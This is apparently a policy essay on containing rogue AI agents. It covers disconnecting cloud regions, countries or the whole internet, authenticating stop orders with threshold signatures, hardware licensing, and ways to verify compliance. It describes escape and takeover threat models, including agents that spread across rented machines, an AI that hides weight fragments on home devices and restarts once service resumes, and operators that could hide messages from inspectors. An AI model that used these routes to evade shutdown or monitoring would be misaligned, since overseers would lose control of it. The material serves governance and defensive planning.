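OpenAI decided what the outside reviewers would examine. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover OpenAI's response, its planned repairs or the later intrusion into its own systems. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did, but have to rely on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped the agents in June and whether the repairs would work. An oversight body would most need independent answers to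 those two questions.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they spent six days on the premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say that some of their decisions about wording and redaction were influenced by a fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

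METR wants independent investigators to trace the causes of an incident back to the model's training and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would remove them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Aviation already divides the work this way. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days of a serious accident and aim to finish the final one within a year.

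An AI oversight body could require the same two reports. The first would tell other operators what to look for and which credentials or software to replace. The final report would cover the causes, the decisions people made during the incident and the results of the tests before each stage of the restart. Investigators should hold back the details of a flaw until the software's maker has released a fix. In October, OpenAI disclosed a flaw that its agents had found in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, while testing the company's defences. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security risk, but had not released a new version, which left many users running the vulnerable one.

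## Disconnecting whole networks or regions

The measures described so far work only if somebody knows which machines to stop. Suppose the second agent has copied itself to several thousand rented machines in Singapore, under the names of several hundred customers. The cloud company can see that something is wrong but cannot tell the agent's machines from those of real businesses. It could close the entire *cloud region*, a group of data centres that it runs as one unit. If the agent had also spread to other cloud companies, Singapore's government might consider cutting the country's internet links to the rest of the world.

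Disconnecting a whole network or region would cut off service for many people, most of whom have nothing to do with the agent. Closing a cloud region already belongs to Class 1 in Gruetzemacher's classification. The ITU's constitution and Article 41 of the UN Charter give states legal grounds for cutting international links, but do not explain how to make a cut effective.

### How to cut off a region or a country

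A cloud company runs each region through control software that starts and stops virtual machines, assigns addresses and checks logins. To close a region, engineers would refuse requests for new machines, block traffic at the region's outer routers and then freeze the machines inside. They would have to keep the control software running until the end because they need it for every other step. Each company can do this only in its own regions.

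Cutting off a country usually means changing how traffic is routed to it. The internet consists of many networks, each belonging to a phone company, a university or some other organisation. Each network uses the *Border Gateway Protocol* (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach through it. If it withdraws the announcement, routers elsewhere delete the route.

During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and about 3,500 routes disappeared within roughly half an hour. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. Service returned on 2 February. The cut was quick because a handful of companies carried nearly all of Egypt's traffic, and all had to obey the same government.

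Engineers can also switch off the equipment where undersea cables come ashore, or at *internet exchange points*, the buildings where networks pass traffic to one another. A country with only one cable is easy to isolate. A volcanic eruption broke Tonga's in January 2022, and the repair took five weeks. Singapore would be harder to isolate because it has more than 20 cables.

Another target is the *domain name system* (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. The *root servers* at the top of this system direct other computers to the servers for names ending in .com or .ie.

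Cutting a country's outside links doesn't stop traffic within it. If Singapore disconnected, the hospital in Nairobi would be safe from the copies in Singapore, but those copies could still attack hospitals in Singapore. Disconnecting a country therefore works best when the agents are on one side of the border and their targets are on the other.

### RAND's analysis of a worldwide shutdown

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered the extreme case of an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. He looked for measures with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, and shutting down the internet was one of three candidates.

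| Method | Who would have to act | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes | All or nearly all of the largest backbone companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Traffic on smaller and private networks that set up their own routes |
| Switch off the root name servers | 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | Anything sent to a numerical address, and lookups that use stored copies |
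| Unplug exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links, satellites and connections within countries |

Withdrawing routes would make most of the internet unreachable, but monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up new routes through machines it controlled. A possible shortcut is to invalidate the backbone companies' routes using the cryptographic certificates that some networks use to check each other's route announcements. Anyone who controlled the five regional registries at the top of the certificate system could do this, but too few networks check the certificates for it to work well today.

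The name servers look easier, because the three operators outside the United States are in friendly countries: Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of recent answers, so Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. He also points out that names exist for people's convenience, and an AI system can store the numerical addresses it needs.

Unplugging equipment would be the most thorough method and the hardest. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though an AI system that needs little bandwidth could use the remaining connections. Vermeer judges complete physical disconnection impossible on any useful timescale.

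He concludes that attacks on routing or the domain name system might shut down the internet temporarily, but only under assumptions he considers doubtful. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

The other two candidates are little better. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse by an unknown amount, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. The second candidate is to release AI tools that hunt the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work but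 calls it highly speculative, and the tools could themselves escape control.

The paper considers only what one country could do alone, so its findings are bleaker than they would be for a coordinated response. Vermeer leaves out local measures such as network segmentation or cutting power to data centres, and suggests that rapid action agreed with partners beforehand could make other options available. This is a fairly good argument for an international body, provided the body plans before the emergency.

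American control extends further over cloud services than over routing. Lawfare points out that even a European-owned service may depend on American chips, software, models or updates, which Washington can restrict through sanctions and export rules. Such restrictions could weaken a foreign cloud company over time, but they would probably not stop machines that are already running.

### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia

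Two of the organisations whose help a worldwide shutdown would need have already refused Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the domain name system. He asked it to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke the security certificates of websites using them, and shut down root servers in Russia. He also asked RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam-based registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses.

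ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. He said that ICANN's agreed policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own, and that its job was to keep the system working, whatever the provocation, not to impose sanctions. Taking sides, he said, would damage the trust that a shared system depends on. He added that Russians needed the internet to get reliable information, and that ICANN had no control over the certificates.

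RIPE NCC's board held that political disputes and wars should not affect people's means of communication. The registry also feared that abandoning neutrality would endanger the cooperation that lets networks in rival countries use a single register of addresses. Even if it had agreed, deleting an entry from the register would not by itself have stopped a Russian company from announcing the same addresses to neighbouring networks.

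If an AI system were attacking every country, nobody would be asking ICANN to take sides in a war. But the refusals were also based on the lack of any rule permitting such a step, and an AI emergency wouldn't change that. ICANN and RIPE NCC each run one of the root servers, so Vermeer's easiest option would require both to cooperate or be coerced. A neutral register is valuable in ordinary times, and many governments would be tempted to use a power to delete countries from it. An oversight body would do better to direct its orders at cloud companies and network operators.

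In March 2022 two large American backbone companies, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving Russian customers. Cogent's chief executive said he did not want anyone to use the company's network for cyberattacks from Russia. Russia stayed online through other providers, with somewhat less capacity.

### What government shutdowns cost

The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. The count includes cases where a government blocked a single messaging service or slowed connections in one district, so few of the shutdowns resembled Egypt's.

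Top10VPN, a VPN review website with a commercial interest in the subject, estimated that major shutdowns in 2024 cost $7.7 billion. Such estimates generally multiply a country's economic output by the digital share of its economy and by the length of the shutdown. They can be too high because some purchases may only be delayed, or far too low because they leave out much informal trade and the harm to people who cannot call an ambulance.

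In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that an internet shutdown would cost a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For Britain, with about 69 million people, that comes to $163 million a day, or less than 2 per cent of daily national output. This seems too low for a country where shops take mostly card payments and hospitals keep electronic records. The OECD estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown caused a direct loss of $90 million, but it counted only telecommunications and internet services and left out tourism, call centres and online trade.

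These estimates are a poor guide to the cost of disconnecting networks in several countries at once. They assume that the tenth day costs as much as the first, but a pharmacy that can work from its stock for a day may run out within ten. They also come from countries that could still get help from working banks and suppliers abroad.

### What a cloud outage costs

On 20 October 2025 a large part of Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia failed. Two automated programs interfered with each other and left the address record of an important database service empty. Engineers restored the address within about three hours, but the region took nearly 15 hours to recover because many other services had stopped or built up backlogs. Snapchat, Signal, several British banks and the British tax authority had problems.

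The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 17 million user reports. The risk-analysis company CyberCube estimated losses at between $38 million and $581 million, excluding uninsured losses.

Since there was no attack, all of this harm came from losing the service, so the outage is better evidence of the harm from closing a region than most cyberattacks are. It probably understates that harm, because many machines already running in Virginia kept working. The outage also spread abroad, partly because some of Amazon's worldwide functions depended on Virginia. If Singapore ordered a region closed, businesses in countries that had no part in the decision might lose service too.

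American officials repeatedly stressed that a series of technology outages in November 2026 did not result from deliberate attacks, and President Trump replaced the country's top cybersecurity official, according to PBS News' *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, expected updates to AI models and computing systems to cause more disruptions (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain 'resilient'*). In the first hour, a bad update can look much like an attack, and an authority that disconnected a region on that evidence would cause another outage.

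### Harm from the attack and harm from the disconnection

Ireland's health service shut down all its computer systems and cut the national health network off from the internet on 14 May 2021, when ransomware began to encrypt its machines. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. The attackers handed over a decryption key six days later, but restoring 1,075 of the 1,087 applications took until 21 September, according to PwC's review. The service's chief executive expected the cost to be at least €100 million.

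Part of that harm would have occurred anyway, because the attackers had already encrypted many servers and stolen data. The disconnection added to it by cutting off hospitals with clean machines from email and shared patient records. Nobody can measure how much more damage the ransomware would have done if it had kept spreading, but disconnecting was still reasonable because the network was flat, the staff did not know how far the attackers had got, and they could reconnect a clean machine much sooner than rebuild an encrypted one.

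The two kinds of harm are easier to separate at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A week before the Irish attack, ransomware hit the company's business computers. Investigators found no sign that the intruders had reached the pipeline's control systems, but the company shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution. Petrol stations across the south-east ran dry. The ransomware did not cause those shortages directly, and Colonial might have avoided most of them if it could have shown quickly that its control systems were clean.

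Both organisations disconnected only their own systems, and both decided within hours, although neither knew how far the attackers had got. A government disconnecting a region would be deciding for thousands of companies, and would usually know even less about each one.

### The price of the highest class

Gruetzemacher accepts that the Class 2 shutdowns of power and production would almost certainly be catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve them for when people were about to lose control of their future, and he asks for very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He acknowledges that such evidence may not arrive quickly. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help If AI* mentions Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI might cause a temporary blackout of financial or power systems,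 whereas a Class 2 order would deliberately cause a larger blackout.

Gruetzemacher suggests that an authority should use a class of measures once the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. For disconnection, this threshold is too low unless the threat is certain and disconnecting would prevent all of the harm. If the threat is 50 per cent likely and disconnecting would prevent half of the harm, the harm has to be at least four times the damage that disconnection would do.

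Even a shutdown this drastic might not last long enough. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, an AI system hides pieces of its weights on home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When governments are reported to be restoring service, the program reassembles the pieces and restarts the system. The surest defence would be to replace the networks and computers before reconnecting anything, or to leave them off indefinitely, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to do either.

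He wants governments to limit the harm from a long shutdown by preparing supplies of food, medicine and power in advance. Leaders would then be more willing to order one if they had to, and an AI system planning to take over would have more reason to doubt its chances. The effect on an AI system is much more speculative than the effect on leaders, which is easy to believe. The preparations would be useful in any case, since storms and ordinary cyberattacks also cause long outages.

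### Whether a last resort has to be a single switch

Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that powerful machines such as subways, factories and power grids routinely have emergency stops. He also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters wanted AI companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. If officials can only request a shutdown, an operator can delay until they give up. But the bill and the poll are about switching off a company's own models, so the poll doesn't show that voters would accept losing their internet connection.

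Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fox News in November 2026 that no single kill switch would solve every problem. NDTV quotes her as saying there are "different layers of places where you can put in emergency overrides", and that these can help with some threats. But an AI system may run on computers outside American jurisdiction, or run entirely on its own. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that a powerful system runs across many computers, so it can't be shut off at a single point, and that companies are experimenting with several layers of defence.

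Toner's objection about reach is correct, and Vermeer's findings support it. There is still a case for a last resort, because it can consist of many prepared cuts in many countries, each under the authority of that country's government. Each cut would need a person able to order it, an engineer who has practised it and an agreement with neighbouring countries about when to use it. Practice also matters for senior decision-makers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played a US National Security Council committee facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

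### When a cut could do more good than harm

The figures in this table are invented, apart from rough values for daily economic output. The country's economy is about the size of Britain's, which produces about $10 billion a day, and the world produces about $300 billion. In this example, both cuts halve output while they last. The last column applies the earlier rule to a threat that is 50 per cent likely. That rule compares a measure's cost with the harm it would probably prevent.

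| Cut | Cost | Share of the harm averted | Harm at which the cut breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud region for two days | $1.2 billion | 80% | $3 billion |
| One country for five days | $25 billion | 20% | $250 billion |
| The whole internet for ten days | $1.5 trillion | 30% | $10 trillion |

Closing the region averts the largest share because the example places most of the agent's copies there. The national cut does worse because copies abroad keep working and those at home can still reach domestic targets. If the threat were only 5 per cent likely, each figure in the last column would be ten times higher. The costs exclude deaths, which would weigh heavily against the two larger cuts.

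Closing a cloud region can therefore be worthwhile when it holds most of the copies, the company cannot tell them apart from its customers' machines, and the attack threatens something like a country's hospitals or power supply. Closure would be easier to justify if the region held little besides AI work. Barnett and colleagues propose concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centres, which would let an authority close those buildings and leave banks and hospitals connected.

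Disconnecting a whole country makes sense more rarely, mainly when the country is small, has few international links, faces an attack from abroad and can keep its essential services running by itself. Even then, blocking traffic from the attacking networks would usually achieve most of the benefit with much less disruption.

In this example, a worldwide cut would have to prevent harm equal to about a month of the world's output to break even, and Vermeer doubts that anyone could carry one out. It could be justified only if AI systems were close to taking away people's ability to respond at all and people already had a way to remove those systems while the networks were down. The hunting tools he describes might one day make this removal possible, but they do not exist yet.

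## Authenticating orders and checking that they are obeyed

At 3 am the cloud company in Singapore receives an order to freeze every machine rented with a certain payment card. If the night shift ignores a genuine order, the second agent keeps attacking the hospital in Nairobi, but obeying a forged one may shut down another hospital's records. A criminal seeking a ransom, a company trying to hurt a rival or a hijacked AI system might try to forge such an order or block a real one.

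### Stop signals that outsiders can send

Railways already have this problem with emergency braking. On 5 April 2026, three passenger trains and an empty one made emergency stops on Taiwan's high-speed line after an alarm that no employee had sent. Prosecutors charged a university student in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026). *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年* (張, 2026) reports that the indictment alleges he loaded the railway's radio settings onto a handheld radio, guessed the identity number of a genuine one and held down the alarm key for three seconds. The control centre's computer automatically passed the alarm to nearby drivers. The four trains lost a total of 48 minutes.

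Controllers contacted the sender only after the trains had stopped. The railway company said he contradicted himself and then broke off contact (Shan, 2026, *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail*). The company has since renewed its radios' identifiers, strengthened its identity checks and begun detecting radios that register from unexpected places, according to SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善*.

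Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* reported that saboteurs stopped at least 20 trains in Poland in August 2023 by broadcasting a radio signal that had no authentication. In July 2025, CISA warned that attackers could forge brake commands to devices on American freight trains because the commands carried only a checksum. A checksum shows whether interference has garbled a message, but anyone can calculate one, so it doesn't show who sent the message.

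### What a genuine order has to contain

Unlike a checksum, a *digital signature* shows that an order came from the oversight body. The body keeps a secret number, its private key, and gives every operator a matching public key in advance. A program calculates the signature from the private key and the text of the order. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce one without the private key. If someone changes even a single address in the order, the check fails.

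An attacker could still record a genuine order and send it again a month later. Each order therefore needs a serial number, which the operator accepts only once, and a time after which the order is void. It should also name the operator, the machines, the measure and the hour at which the measure ends. The message that lifts an order needs the same protection, since a forged one could lead the operator to reconnect an agent that is still dangerous.

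The order normally reaches the operator through its national authority, which can check the body's signature and add its own. The operator's staff then need to recognise only the national authority's signature. A valid signature proves that somebody used the right key, but not that the key's owner used it or that officials gave the order for honest reasons.

The operator should therefore confirm a drastic order through a second channel, for example by calling a telephone number it recorded before the emergency. In Taiwan, a call before the alarm reached the drivers might have exposed the impostor, but it would also have delayed a real alarm when every second mattered. AI operators can usually act immediately and still verify the order. The cloud company could block the machines' outgoing traffic at once, which is easy to undo, and then make the call before it freezes anything.

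The second channel for confirming an order must not depend on the same network or logins as the first, because an attacker may already have compromised them. AI can also imitate voices, so the person who answers the telephone should read out a one-time code.

### How many keyholders should sign

Anyone who steals the body's only private key can give orders to every operator that trusts that key. Dividing the authority among several keyholders reduces this risk but makes it harder to issue a genuine order.

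In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul an election because one of its three election trustees had irretrievably lost his key, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association required all three trustees to decrypt the votes so that no two of them could collude. heise online's *WTF* reports that members had spent a month voting to fill seven posts. The association then changed its rule so that any two of the three keys would be enough, Turner reported for the technology site Digit.

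In an illustrative example, an oversight body has five keyholders. Attackers have a 5 per cent chance of controlling any given key, and each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach in an emergency. If these events are independent, the chance that attackers control exactly three keys is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113 per cent, because there are ten ways to choose three keyholders from five. Adding the chances that they control four or five keys gives a 0.116 per cent chance that they control at least three.

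| Signatures required | Chance that attackers can forge an order | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 5% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys makes both forgery and the failure of a genuine order much less likely than relying on one key. Requiring all five almost rules out forgery, but a genuine order then fails about two times in five. An attacker who controls a key can also refuse to sign with it. If every compromised key counts as missing too, a genuine order fails about 2.4 per cent of the time under the three-of-five rule.

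The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each key is compromised independently. If there were also a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in the signing software exposed all five keys at once, the risk of forgery would rise from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent. Most of that risk would come from the software, so adding more keyholders who use the same software would hardly reduce it.

A shared building can have a similar effect. ICANN brings together at least three of seven keyholders for a ceremony whenever it uses the master signing key of the domain name system. In February 2020, staff could not open a safe at the site, which delayed the ceremony for several days. Having more keyholders willing to attend would not have prevented the delay.

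The keyholders' employers and governments matter just as much. If three of the five keyholders are officials of one government, that government can issue an order alone and block orders that everyone else supports. A limit of two keyholders per government prevents both. But if a government tells its two keyholders to refuse, the other three must all be available, and a genuine order fails 27 per cent of the time. A body that expects such refusals needs more than five keyholders, spread across several governments, employers and suppliers of signing software.

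The steps above involve people approving a message, which existing technology can handle. Some researchers would also build the approval into the chips, so that a large training run could start only after several parties had signed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates that idea as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

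### What should happen when no message arrives

If an attacker cuts the operator's link to the authority, an order to stop won't arrive and the dangerous system will keep running. The alternative is to require the operator to keep renewing a permission to run it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this as *offline licensing*. A cryptographic key lets an AI chip do a certain amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another key. An authority could stop a system by withholding the next licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such a scheme as an international pause button and names forged licences as a key risk.

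When an AI system needs a renewed licence to keep running, blocking a message shuts it down instead of keeping it running. An attacker could therefore shut down a hospital's AI system by preventing the renewal, without forging an order. Railways have similarly chosen to stop trains when communication fails. On 23 June 2026, Germany's national rail operator halted trains across the country when the radio system it uses to coordinate them failed, according to Guldogan (2026), in *Trains across Germany briefly halted due to communications system failure*. A Polish transport-security expert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* warned that losing the same type of radio link also triggers emergency braking, so an attacker can stop a train by jamming the link instead of forging a stop signal.

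The case for stopping by default is strongest when a system can do great harm and few people depend on it, such as one being tested for hacking ability in a laboratory. If the halt proves unnecessary, some researchers lose a day's work. A hospital's system should normally keep running, perhaps without internet access or the power to act on its own, because stopping it can hurt patients. Gruetzemacher's rule that a failed circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected therefore suits the laboratory much better than the hospital.

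A grace period is a possible compromise. Suppose a site renews its licence every day and the renewal fails for innocent reasons one day in 100. If the chips stop after one failure, the site loses service three or four times a year. If they stop only after three failures in a row, and the failures are independent, the site loses service less than once in 2,000 years. But the authority may then have to wait three days for a dangerous system to stop. Licences are therefore better suited to enforcing a long-term restriction than to an emergency, when the authority has to rely mainly on a signed order.

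The hardware for this is not ready yet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. According to Ansari's review, the blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of a large chip's area, but the design still needs research and development. Even after a manufacturer adopts it, older chips will remain in use for years.

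An emergency order needs an expiry date to limit the damage from a forgery that nobody notices. But an intruder could block a renewal and wait for the order to lapse, so the body should send the renewal well before the deadline. If an order expires, the operator should ask its national authority before reconnecting anything.

Rehearsals reveal lost keys and outdated telephone numbers before a real order has to be sent. If a monthly test cut the chance that a keyholder was unavailable from 10 to 5 per cent, the failure rate under the three-of-five rule would fall from 0.9 to 0.12 per cent. The test has to follow the same route as a real order, ending with the engineer who would carry it out. It also needs a signed label that tells the operator's software it is a drill. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a real missile alert during a drill and took 38 minutes to send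 a correction, partly because nobody had prepared one.

### Checking obedience from outside

An operator may refuse an order while claiming to obey it, or may wrongly believe that it has stopped everything, as OpenAI did in July. The oversight body needs its own evidence, preferably gathered without administrator access, because anyone who can log in to check a system can usually also damage it or copy its secrets.

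The simplest measures are easy to check. An official can send a request with a suspended customer's key and see whether the gateway refuses it. The hospital's logs show whether the password attempts have stopped, though if they have, the agent may only have paused or changed its address.

**Power measurement** is good evidence of a complete shutdown. A data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, draws about 10 megawatts, which is easy to distinguish from the draw of an idle building. But shutting down only five of those chips would lower the reading by about 0.05 per cent, far less than ordinary variation. Ansari adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

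**Network measurement** can show whether an isolated segment is still sending traffic. Checking a system that remains in service is harder, because its traffic contains customers' data and trade secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that takes a cryptographic fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. The inspector can later pick some fingerprints and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspector. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, a random check of 3,200 records has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

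In this design, neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter on the optical fibre lets the operator see exactly what the inspector receives. The device also rewrites small fields in the traffic and changes its timing, because an operator could hide messages in either. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but they have published only a design. The device would make the results of forbidden work harder to smuggle out, but would not stop the work itself.

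An operator will find it much harder to rewrite a log with linked fingerprints unnoticed if the body obtains the latest fingerprint as soon as it issues the order. The operator can still leave an event out from the start, but comparing the log with network records from separate equipment would reveal some omissions.

**Fingerprints of weights** have a similar weakness. An operator could send a stored copy of the correct fingerprint without reading the file. The inspector can prevent this by sending a fresh random number and asking for a fingerprint of the number and the weights together. For a 2-terabyte file that the machine reads at 2 gigabytes a second, computing the answer takes about 17 minutes. A correct answer shows that the operator has an intact copy of the approved model, and it reveals nothing useful about the model's contents. But it does not show that the chips are running that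 model, or that the operator has deleted every copy it was supposed to delete.

**Remote attestation** is meant to show that a machine is running the approved software. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a report of the software it started. Nvidia's H100 has this function for customers who do not fully trust their cloud provider. According to Ansari, existing versions did not yet cover workloads spread across many AI chips, and the method still needs research before it could withstand a government with physical access to the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly broken comparable protections in Intel's processors.

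**Checking a chip's location** relies on the speed of light. A server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer. If the answer comes back within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Nairobi could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 50 milliseconds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the method as novel and not invasive. It notes that such methods detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based location tracking their lowest readiness rating, which means it lacked even working prototypes. Ansari is more optimistic about a software version for existing chips, which might need a few dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years.

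**Inspectors on site** need no new technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. For an emergency order, inspectors could seal the power connections and return later to check that the seals were unbroken. Ansari considers it more realistic to make tampering detectable, as in nuclear inspections, than to make equipment that nobody can tamper with.

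| Method | State of development | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Power measurement | In use | How busy the site is |
| Fingerprinting all network traffic | Detailed design | Volume and timing; the contents stay in a secure facility |
| Linked logs | In use | Only fingerprints, until an inspector asks to read entries |
| Fingerprints of weights | In use for checking files | Whether a copy matches the approved model |
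| Remote attestation | Commercial product; treaty-grade version needs research | Which software a chip started |
| Chip location by signal delay | Proposed, and feasible soon in software | Roughly where the chips are |
| Computing meters and off-switches in chips | Proposed | How much work a chip has done |
| Inspectors on site | Possible now | Equipment, layout and perhaps details of the work |

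The most mature method for checking a whole site therefore also reveals the most about it. Power and location data could reveal the existence or activity of a military data centre, though they may seem harmless for a commercial cloud. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, and their draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites. Under the text on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the new agency would also have to keep as much sensitive information as possible out of its reports on research bans. An emergency body could similarly let inspectors report only whether the operator had carried out the order, and seal the detailed evidence in case of a dispute.

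### Copies and computers that nobody declared

Every method in the table starts from a known chip or building, so none would help with an agent that had moved to a machine the inspectors didn't know about.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Satellites can recognise a site with the capacity of about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

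They conclude that a site of 10,000 or more would mostly be detectable if nobody was trying to hide it, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The lower figure rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. That figure is still a poor basis for an emergency search, because running a copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training a new one. Scher and colleagues would forbid groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, a limit several hundred times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find.

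Whistleblowers, sales records and electricity bills can narrow the gap over months. During an attack, the most useful lead is usually the address from which the agent contacts its victim, which may identify a cloud company that can stop it. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, but warn that finding copies that have spread to home computers or a network of hijacked machines could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". An inspector can therefore certify that the company in Singapore froze the machines named in the order, but not that the agent has no other copies.

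## Preventing overreach

Because no inspector can certify that an agent has no other copies, officials can always find a reason to extend an emergency order or apply it to more machines. Most of them will mean well, but an order that stops a dangerous model also removes a competitor from the market, and some governments would welcome that. The order may also cut off a service for people in other countries, who have no vote or lawyer where it is enforced.

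### Four ways of going too far

An emergency order can be too broad, last too long, or serve somebody's commercial or political interests. Officials can also get used to emergency powers and apply them to problems that ordinary rules could handle.

| Form of overreach | Sign | Rules meant to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Many people with no connection to the threat lose service, and nobody has recorded why a milder measure would fail | Least restrictive measure; written reasons; compensation |
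| Too long | The order has no end date, or officials renew it on old evidence | Automatic expiry; new evidence for each renewal |
| For trade or political advantage | Officials treat similar models differently, or a rival gains | Independent review; notice to those affected |
| Gradually normal | Orders become more frequent and the incidents less serious | Published records; a regular vote on whether to keep the power |

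Officials can evade the rule about the least restrictive measure by describing the threat too broadly. If the threat is that foreigners can use a powerful model, only cutting off all foreigners removes it. If the threat is a known trick for getting past one filter, rerouting programming requests may be enough. Officials should therefore have to describe the threat in writing first, then list the milder measures they considered and explain why each would fail. On Anthropic's account, the letter that led to the Fable 5 suspension would not have met this requirement. Rasser quotes the company's complaint that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

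A hypothetical example shows why orders tend to last too long. A suspension costs $10 million a day. It averts $80 million of harm on the first day, and on each later day it averts 20 per cent less than the day before, because likely victims change their passwords and repair their software. From the eleventh day, the suspension costs more than it averts. After 30 days it has averted about $400 million of harm at a cost of $300 million, so officials can truthfully claim that it was worthwhile overall, even though the last 20 days cost almost $160 million more than they averted. Whoever decides on a renewal should consider only the costs and benefits of the next few days.

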